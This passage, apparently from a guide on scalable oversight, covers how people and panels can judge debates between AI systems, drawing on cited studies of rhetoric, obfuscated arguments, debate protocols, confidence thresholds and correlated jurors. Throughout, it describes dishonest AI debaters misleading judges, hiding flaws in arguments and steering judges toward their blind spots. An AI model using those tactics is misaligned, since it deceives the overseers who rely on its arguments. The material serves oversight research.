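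A false statement is evidence about the debater who made it, but the judge still has to ask whether the answer depends on it. Michael and colleagues didn't tell their judges to punish lies heavily, but the judges usually ruled against a debater they had caught in an obvious one. This sometimes led them to the wrong answer, because the honest debater had misread the story or the dishonest one had persuaded the judge that the honest one was lying.

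### How far style can move a verdict

In the detective-story debates, Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's arguments while keeping the evidence nearly the same. The techniques they tested included padding, jargon, fallacies, and repeatedly returning to the debater's opening facts as the frame for everything else. Judgments shifted towards the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for padding, but none was statistically significant, since only about 75 judges saw each one.

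Liu and colleagues decided which version each judge read, so the rewriting probably caused the overall shift. Everyday rhetoric may have a smaller effect, because they kept a rewritten debate only if it swayed at least one of six AI models and pushed none the other way. Their judges also couldn't ask questions.

It is less clear whether judges can protect themselves by looking out for rhetoric. Of the 297 people who judged a rewritten debate, 88 correctly named the rewritten side when asked afterwards. They had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. This correlation may not mean that noticing the rhetoric protected them, because people who had already rejected a side may have been readier to call it biased. The 88 were no more accurate than the others (52% compared with 51%). The researchers had added rhetoric to the true side as often as to the false one,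 so a judge who marked down whichever side used it would lose about as many right answers as wrong ones. Of the people who read a debate with no added rhetoric, 49% still reported noticing bias.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this gap to speaking order, but the stories in which that side spoke first may just have been easier. They used only four stories, two with each order, and kept the same order in every version of a story. An organizer can avoid this uncertainty by having half the judges of each question hear the sides in the opposite order, which would also balance out any real order effect.

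The advice to look for physical evidence has a similar weakness. Among the 242 judges whose written explanations the researchers analyzed, 56 relied mainly on physical evidence. Of these, 77% were right, compared with 46% of the others. But 53 of the 56 had judged one of the two stories in which judges did best. In one of these, about a stolen necklace, 85% of those who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 25% of the rest. Many of the rest noticed a colonel's large pockets but overlooked some heel marks. In the other story, those who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest. They were also no less likely to side with the debater who used the added rhetoric.

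Confidence and experience didn't help either. Judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time, and people who knew detective stories well were, if anything, less accurate than people who didn't. An organizer could instead reduce differences in style before the judge reads anything, by holding both sides to the same length and having software rewrite both cases in plain language. The software might drop something important, so the debaters should be able to object to its version.

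### Checking what a critic says

An opponent can point the judge to where a case fails, but she then has to check it herself. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* compares AI judges that checked such claims with AI judges that didn't. For example, a critic might claim that a program gives the wrong output for a certain input. A judge that checks works through the program with that input, while one that doesn't writes that the critic has raised a concern, weighs this against the author's confident reply and picks a side.

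The researchers reviewed transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict and counted how often it had worked something out for itself. In the three pairings of models where the critic improved the judge's accuracy, the judge had done so in 91% to 100% of these transcripts. In the two pairings where the critic made no difference to accuracy, the rates were 31% and 53%. Without a critic, the rates for the same two judges were 82% and 67%, so adding a critic seems to have made them do less of their own checking.

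The critic also has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and in the two pairings that didn't benefit, it was only about as good as the judge. The experiment can't show which condition matters more, because it had only five pairings and both conditions failed in the same two. It also didn't involve human judges. But Ruth can test both conditions on her practice questions by measuring how often the critic is right and noting whether she verified its objections or just wrote them down.

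In the pairings that benefited, the critic's first message produced the whole improvement, and later replies made no measurable difference. The judge could see the full problem and the proposed answer, so it could test each objection immediately. But if a judge can't see the source, a reply may be her only way to learn that a quotation was taken out of context.

### Why a few checks can make a judge worse

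One experiment with AI judges used questions about three invented continents. Two copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B debated each question, and both could read a page-long description of the continent. The judge couldn't see the description, but it could ask another copy of Llama whether the text supported a particular assertion. That copy was supposed to answer yes, no or "not addressed".

| Checks allowed | Dishonest debater's wins, stronger judge | Dishonest debater's wins, weaker judge |
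|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0% | Not tested |

Judges with one, two or five checks did worse than judges with none. The figure for 20 checks comes from only 39 debates, whereas each of the others comes from 318.

The transcripts showed two kinds of mistake. In one, which accounted for about 60% of the cases where checking misled the stronger judge, the judge asked about something the honest debater had said and got a misleading "no". For instance, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty of 200 units of iron "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but didn't mention whether there had been a dispute. The checker should have answered "not addressed", but it answered "no", which undermined the honest debater's case.

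In about 80% of the cases where checking misled the weaker judge, it had confirmed something true but irrelevant. It picked a statement by the dishonest debater, learned that the text supported the statement, and then gave that debater credit for the whole case. People may well do the same. For example, confirming that nobody in town had heard of Haron Gorka wouldn't help a judge choose between the two answers, because that fact fits both.

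Ruth can guard against this by writing down, before she runs a check, what result she would expect if the program were sound and what result if it were faulty. If the two results are the same, the check can't help her choose, and she should run a different one. She should also ask about only one fact per question, so that a "no" can't refer to some incidental detail. And when she has time for only a few checks, she shouldn't treat unchecked claims as confirmed.

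### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the examples so far, an opponent or a judge could find the flaw by looking in the right place. When Alice counted prime numbers, the judge could catch her only because Bob knew which half of her total was wrong. In other cases he may not know. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates with human judges and human debaters, and found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no fix for it.

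Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with another question about primes. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A fast test can show both debaters that the number has factors, but nobody knows a fast way to find them. Alice divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he can't tell which. If only one range contains a factor and he has to guess each time, then after six rounds of splitting he has about a one in a million chance of still being in the range that contains it.

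The judge has no good way to rule on this. If she accepts every argument in which Bob can't point to the flaw, Alice wins with a falsehood. But if she rejects an argument whenever Bob insists it has a flaw somewhere, he can defeat every long argument, including correct ones.

One solution is to make Alice write out every step of her argument in a form that a person could check. That may be impossible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument can be short in a form that an AI can check but far too long to write out in a form that a person can check. The debaters then have to use the short version as a guide to a few parts of the long one, which makes obfuscation possible.

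### Letting the opponent give odds

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose prover-estimator debate, in which Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a smaller claim where she thinks Bob's probability is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the claim she picked until they reach something a person can judge. Alice scores by predicting the direction of Bob's errors, and scores more for larger errors.

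In the example with ten ranges, Bob can say that exactly one range contains a factor and give each a 10% chance. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either. She will probably pick a range without one, and Bob's estimate for that range is off by only ten percentage points. When she splits it into ten again, he is off by about one point for each part. Because these errors are so small, Alice has little to gain from her false claim, even though nobody ever finds the factor.

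The result assumes that an honest Alice can split her claim into parts she can answer, and that the person who judges the last small claim gets it right. Bob may also need somewhat more computing power than Alice. The guarantee covers Alice's average result over many questions, so it gives developers a sound way to train debaters, but a judge can't use it to confirm that a particular verdict is correct.

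The most restrictive assumption is stability, which means that small errors in the parts must not greatly affect the whole. If each part's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the main answer must change with probability at most ρε, where ρ is fairly small. Suppose a claim is true if most studies of a drug found that it works, and two thirds of them did. A quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. Ruth's twelve-step proof is much less stable because a mistake in any step invalidates it, so ρ is 12.

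An honest Alice may lose while defending a true claim if she can find only an unstable way to split it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol then errs towards rejecting claims. They suggest that future protocols could require Lean proofs for the mathematical parts of a case and keep debate for the parts that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. An early version of their main theorem defined stability incorrectly, and they corrected it in 2026.

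Responding to *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes was impressed by the formal work but didn't think it should substantially change people's minds about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. One attempt to train language models with the protocol, on multiple-choice questions about long texts, failed. The researchers attributed this to a mismatch between what the theory assumes and how language models learn, and thought larger models alone wouldn't fix it.

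### Choosing what to check at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer protocol that is closer to something Ruth could do by hand. Alice again splits her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob can then either pick one part to examine or object that the argument is too sensitive to mistakes in individual parts.

Suppose everyone agrees that a claim is true if most of the papers on a subject are correct and support it. Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. That is a quarter of the ones she counted as support, so a randomly chosen supporting paper has at least a 25% chance of exposing her. If Ruth checked eleven at random, a false claim would have at most about a 4% chance of passing every check. If Alice says instead that 50 of 99 papers support the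 claim, a single bad one would reverse the result, and Ruth might have to check all 50. Bob can object to an argument like this second one, and Alice then loses.

The guarantee applies to each question separately, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. But the number of checks grows quickly when the parts also have to be split. If Ruth can't judge a paper directly and has to examine its evidence in the same way, her chance of catching a lie by following one random path through the argument falls from one in four to one in sixteen.

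Alice must not choose which papers to check or which papers count as the literature. If she gathered only papers that favor her side, Ruth could check them all and still reach the wrong answer. A proof like Martin's has one bad step out of twelve, so checking one step at random would find the mistake only one time in twelve. He would do better to have someone check all twelve steps or to test the program.

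### When the person makes the same mistake every time

All these protocols end with a person answering a small question. Asking several people helps if their mistakes are random, but not if they all share a misconception that a debater can exploit.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention systematic human error as an open problem, and Irving has sketched a partial remedy. Suppose people are wrong about at most 2% of a large set of questions, but nobody knows which ones. Bob may replace their answers with his own on up to 2% of the questions, and he chooses which. If both players are ideal, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive mistakes in any 2% of the answers.

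It is hard to choose the set of questions on which to measure human error. People may be wrong about 2% of everyday questions, but trained debaters might bring them very strange questions, which they get wrong much more often. Those strange questions could all fall within 2% of the everyday set, so a 2% allowance for error could let Bob overturn every answer that matters. If the set instead consists of questions that come up in debates, someone has to measure how often people get those wrong, and many of them have no answer key. Teams of experts could spend far longer on a sample and see how often the quick answers hold up. Otherwise, developers could raise the allowance until debates stop producing useful results and then lower it slightly, but that would show only how much error the system can tolerate, not how much people make.

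Ruth can use the idea without the mathematics. Before she gives a verdict, she can ask which of her own judgments would reverse it if they were wrong, and look for separate support for each.

### A judging sheet

Ruth also has to avoid stopping after one round or right after changing her mind. Judges in Michael and colleagues' study did one or the other in a third of the human debates they got wrong, of which there were only about two dozen. In 38% of those debates the judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater, and in 17% the judge misread the question. Ruth can make some of these mistakes less likely by taking notes as she goes.

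Her sheet might look like this after an invented debate in which one AI, Alice, defends a payment program and another, Bob, attacks it.

| Entry | What Ruth writes |
|---|---|
| The question in my own words | Can any payment, including its fee, take out more than the account holds? |
| Before the arguments | 50% that the program is safe. |
| After round one | 75% safe. Alice is clear and Bob is vague, but neither has answered the other yet, so I continue. |
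| The disagreement to test | Bob claims that the program checks the balance before adding the $1 fee. Alice claims that it adds the fee first. |
| What each result would mean | I pay $100 from an account holding $100. If Bob is right, the payment goes through. If Alice is right, the program refuses it. |
| Result | The payment went through, and the balance is −$1. |
| After round two | 5% safe. I have just changed my mind, so I ask for another round and tell Alice to explain the test. |
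| After round three | Alice replies that I tested an old version. The operations team confirms that it is the version customers use. |
| Could one mistake of mine reverse this? | Yes, if the test account allowed an overdraft. I repeated the test with an account that doesn't, and the result was the same. |
| Points I am not counting | Alice's account of the design, which convinced me but which I couldn't check. Bob's true remark that the supplier's other programs have had faults, which doesn't show that this one does. |

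## Turning the session into a verdict: confidence thresholds, abstention and panels

Ruth's test payment left her only 5% confident that Alice's program was safe, so her verdict was easy. Many sessions offer no such test, and a judge who finishes at 70% has to choose whether to answer anyway, abstain, or pass the question to somebody better placed to settle it.

### Answering, abstaining and passing the question on

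In an earlier example, approving a sound program gained the bank $10,000 and approving a faulty one cost it $30,000, so Ruth needed to be more than 75% sure that a program was sound to approve it. If she thinks a program is sound with probability p, approving it gains the bank 40,000p − 30,000 dollars on average, and rejecting it gains nothing.

The bank could also hire a specialist who charges $4,000 and always finds out whether a program is sound. It would then approve only sound programs, so passing the question to the specialist is worth 10,000p − 4,000 dollars. That is better than rejecting when p is above 40%, and better than approving when p is below about 87%. A judge who is 80% sure the program is sound should therefore approve it if she has nobody to ask, but pass the question on if she can.

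Real specialists make mistakes. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), which concerns AI systems that settle bets about real events, recommends handing a question to a human when the AI's confidence is lower than the human's expected accuracy. Ruth could use the same rule with her specialist if the specialist's time cost nothing. She would need to know the specialist's accuracy on the questions she passes on, which is probably lower than their overall accuracy because she answers the easy ones herself.

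It is also safer for Ruth to send the specialist the question and the particular point she couldn't settle than to forward the whole transcript, which would let the AI persuade the specialist too. The same paper cites a finding by Bansal and colleagues that AI explanations made people more willing to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right, so they did no better than people who saw only the AI's confidence.

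Without a specialist, Ruth can abstain. For the bank, this has the same effect as a rejection, since the program stays switched off. But for developers who train an AI on her verdicts, a rejection penalizes the AI that defended the program, while an abstention gives them no label to train on. Michael and colleagues hope that when both debaters' arguments become too complicated to follow, judges will report their uncertainty and debate can "fail gracefully". But if a confusing reply turns a defeat into an abstention, and abstentions carry no penalty, training will reward the losing AI for being confusing. Developers could discourage this by having Ruth record why she abstained and penalizing a debater whose replies she couldn't follow, though this could also penalize correct arguments that are hard to follow.

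### What a threshold buys

The simplest rule for abstaining is a confidence threshold. The judge gives a verdict only if she is at least, say, 75% confident. Researchers can work out what such a rule would have done by dropping the less confident verdicts from finished sessions.

| Debates | Minimum confidence | Verdicts kept | Accuracy of those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, without judge questions | None | 100% | 88% |
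| Khan and colleagues, without judge questions | 75 | 65% | 94% |
| Carro and colleagues | None | 100% | 61.3% |
| Carro and colleagues | 75 | Not reported | 74.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 85 | 27.6% | 75.0% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | None | 100% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 95 | Not reported | 88% |

In Khan and colleagues' debates, discarding verdicts below 75% confidence cut errors from about 12 to 4 per 100 questions. It also removed about 27 right answers along with the 8 wrong ones, because the discarded verdicts were still right about 77% of the time. If an abstention does neither good nor harm, the threshold is worth using only when a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a right one does good.

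Carro and colleagues' results in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* are less encouraging. Confidence was informative, and accuracy rose by almost 13 points at a threshold of 75. But raising the threshold to 85 added only one more point, and a quarter of the remaining verdicts were still wrong. The two studies also measured confidence differently. Khan and colleagues' judges divided their confidence between the two answers, so 50 meant undecided. Carro and colleagues' judges rated their confidence in their chosen answer on a scale from 0, "not at all confident", to 100, and a rating of 75 doesn't clearly mean a 75% chance of being right.

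In Michael and colleagues' human debates, near-certainty raised accuracy even less, by only four points, to the 88% mentioned earlier. An organizer who needed 95% accuracy couldn't have got it by asking for 95% confidence. When the same judges were less than 90% confident, they were right more often than they claimed. In consultancies with human advisers, they were overconfident even below 90%.

Khan and colleagues' judges were underconfident in debates, perhaps partly because they weren't allowed to state a confidence above 95%. A stated 75% from them was safer to rely on than a stated 95% from Michael and colleagues' judges. So Ruth has to set her threshold from her own practice verdicts, and she may find no confidence level above which she was right often enough.

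AI judges need even more care. Khan and colleagues sometimes found GPT-4 Turbo more than 98% confident in one answer, then more than 98% confident in the other after they swapped only the order in which the answers appeared.

### Getting a false answer past the threshold

A confidence threshold removes the mistakes a judge was unsure about, but it doesn't remove the ones she was confident in, which a persuasive AI may be good at producing.

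Suppose Ruth tests an AI on 100 true claims and 100 false ones, and accepts a claim only if she is at least 90% confident in it. She accepts 50 of the true claims and 5 of the false ones, so 91% of the claims she accepts are true. After more training, the AI sounds more authoritative, and she accepts 80 true claims and 60 false ones at the same threshold. Now only 57% of the claims she accepts are true.

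This could look like progress to the bank. Ruth used to reach a confident verdict on about a quarter of the claims and now reaches one on 70%. If the bank tested the AI only on sound programs, it would see the number she approves rise from 50 to 80 and conclude that the new version was better. To find out whether the threshold still works, the bank has to test with false claims and count how many get past it.

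The experiments suggest the danger is greater with a lone adviser. Khan and colleagues found debate verdicts more accurate than consultancy verdicts at every threshold they tried. Carro and colleagues' consultants made judges more confident but no more accurate.

### Adding more judges

An organizer can also ask several people and take the majority verdict. Suppose three judges are each right 60% of the time and make independent mistakes. All three are right with probability 0.6³, or 21.6%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With nine such judges, the majority would be right 73% of the time.

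This is Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785. If every judge is better than chance and they err independently, a majority becomes more accurate as the panel grows, and eventually almost certain to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes later versions with more realistic assumptions. If the judges are worse than chance, enlarging the panel makes the majority less accurate. When independent judges are each right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, and a majority of nine 27%.

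In Khan and colleagues' debates, individual judges were right 88% of the time, and pooling the four to eight human verdicts on each question raised accuracy to between 95% and 98%. The best methods gave more weight to confident judges. One of them added up the confidence that the judges placed on each answer. If two judges put 55% on the first answer and a third puts 95% on the second, the first answer gets 55 + 55 + 5 = 115 points and the second gets 45 + 45 + 95 = 185, so the confident judge outweighs the other two.

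That helps if confident judges are more often right, but it also means an AI may need to make only one juror very sure of a falsehood.

Khan and colleagues couldn't tell whether pooling had evened out the judges' mistakes or the honest debater's. If it evened out the debater's mistakes, an organizer would gain more by running the debate several times and giving jurors different transcripts than by showing them all the same one.

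Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three from people who had judged the same debate separately. The majority was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. With votes weighted by confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. After the debate, the weighted vote was right in two more groups than the simple majority.

These are the largest gains in the study, but they don't show that three judges beat one. In a separate part of the experiment, individuals who had read a debate were right 63.0% of the time before talking to anyone. In the 36 groups where most members started with a false belief about the general subject, the majority was right only 41.7% of the time after the debate. Adding more people like them would probably have made the panel worse.

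### Talking it over

Real juries discuss the case before they vote. In that separate part of the experiment, participants read a debate and then discussed it in text chats of two to four people for 3 to 10 minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to contribute. Accuracy went from 63.0% before the chat to 62.2% after it. About 5% of participants switched to the true statement and slightly more switched away from it, but average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Discussion would therefore have raised more verdicts above a confidence threshold without making them more accurate.

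People who talked with two AI models improved slightly, from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance, and they became more confident too.

An experiment with AI judges showed the risks of panels more clearly. Carro and colleagues instructed copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold true or false beliefs about a subject, then had them read a debate and discuss it in groups of three. Outvoted judges changed their answers 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the researchers required the panel to agree, outvoted judges changed their answers 54% of the time, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49% to 44%.

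In these panels, outvoted judges were more likely to abandon a correct answer (26% of the time) than to switch from a wrong answer to the correct one (18%). The pattern reversed when the panels mixed different models and gave them different personal backgrounds, although the reversal was statistically clear only in panels of seven. Discussion raised the accuracy of the mixed seven-judge panels from 58% to 64%. Because the models and the backgrounds varied together, it is unclear which of them helped. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven made no reliable difference by itself.

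An easy precaution for a human panel is to have everyone write down a verdict and a credence before anyone speaks. The organizer can then count those votes even if the discussion produces a consensus.

### Jurors who share a blind spot

Voudouris proposed juries as a partial remedy for debaters who steer an argument towards the questions a judge gets wrong. He warned that juries help only when the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated. If jurors share a bias, combining their votes can amplify it.

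Adding jurors can make a jury less accurate, even when the average juror is better than chance. Suppose jurors are right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 30% of the time on the other half, for an average of 60%. A majority of three is right 97% of the time on the first kind and 22% on the second, an average of 59%. Nine jurors average 55%, and a huge jury would approach 50%, because it would get almost every question of the second kind wrong.

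And that assumes the two kinds of question come up equally often. If debaters can choose where the argument goes, the dishonest one will steer it toward the second kind. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), by Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata, makes this point about the worst case. A jury has to withstand the hardest claims the debaters can reach, and its accuracy on typical questions is little evidence that it can. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their own experiment, in which the debaters argued for fixed statements, tested only the average case.

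There is a way to estimate how much a panel's overlap costs. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine AI models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, they carry about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. The models' average correlation was 0.39, so the nine of them were worth about 2.2 votes. However many similar models joined the panel, it could never be worth more than 1/φ, or about 2.6.

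The panel of nine models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If the judges had the same individual accuracy but made their errors independently, the panel would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven. Kohli also found that more sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed little of the gap between 72% and 94%.

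Human annotators did better on the same measure, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the study's three question sets. But the study defined the correct answer to each question as the majority view of 100 people. A mistake that most people share would have counted as correct, so this comparison can't detect the kind of error that worries Voudouris. To see which of its judges tend to make mistakes on the same questions, Ruth's bank would need practice questions whose answers somebody has established independently, for instance by running the program.

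A very persuasive AI also changes what a panel's agreement is evidence of. In *When Consensus Acquits*, Dewan considers courts that an outside power can force to agree. Unanimity is then a sign of interference, and the best defense is a rule against convicting on a unanimous vote. Nobody coerces Ruth's panel, but if an AI can convince almost anyone of almost anything, the panel's unanimity is similarly a sign of the AI's influence.

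Suppose the invented persuader from earlier, which convinces people of 99% of true claims and 95% of false ones, faces twelve jurors who react independently. If its claim starts at even odds and it convinces all twelve, the probability that the claim is true rises only to about 62%, or 1.6 to 1. If it convinces only eleven, the probability falls to 24%, even though a majority vote would count eleven to one as overwhelming support. The one holdout is stronger evidence than the other eleven jurors together, because a juror is five times as likely to resist a false claim as a true one.

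### One session, three judges

Ruth, Martin and a third judge, Nadia, have to decide whether another payment program is safe. Alice and Bob disagree about whether two payments that arrive at the same moment can together take out more than the account holds. Alice argues that the program locks the account as soon as a payment comes in. Bob argues that the lock takes effect a few milliseconds later. The judges can't send payments close enough together to check.

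Half of the programs that reach them are sound, and the stakes and the specialist's fee are the same as before. The bank has therefore decided in advance to approve a program above 87% confidence, reject it below 40%, and otherwise pay the specialist.

The judges read the debate separately, and each writes down their probability that the program is safe. Ruth puts 95%, Martin 90% and Nadia 40%. Nadia notes that Alice never answered Bob's point about the gap.

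The program passes by majority vote. A colleague who hasn't read the debate looks up the judges' practice records. When Ruth says 95%, she is right 80% of the time. When Martin says 90%, he is right 75% of the time. Nadia's 40% has been accurate. If their errors were independent, the colleague could multiply the odds, 4 × 3 × 2/3, and get 8 to 1, or 89%, which is just enough to approve.

But the records also show that nearly every false claim that fooled Ruth in practice fooled Martin too. The colleague therefore counts the two as a single vote, using Ruth's odds because they are more favorable to the program. The total drops to 4 × 2/3, or about 2.7 to 1, which is a probability of 73%. The panel abstains and passes the question on.

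The specialist receives the question and Nadia's note, but not Alice's speeches. On a copy of the system, she sends two $80 payments from an account holding $100, one millisecond apart. Both go through, leaving a balance of −$60. The bank rejects the program, and the colleague adds the session to the list of those Ruth and Martin both got wrong.
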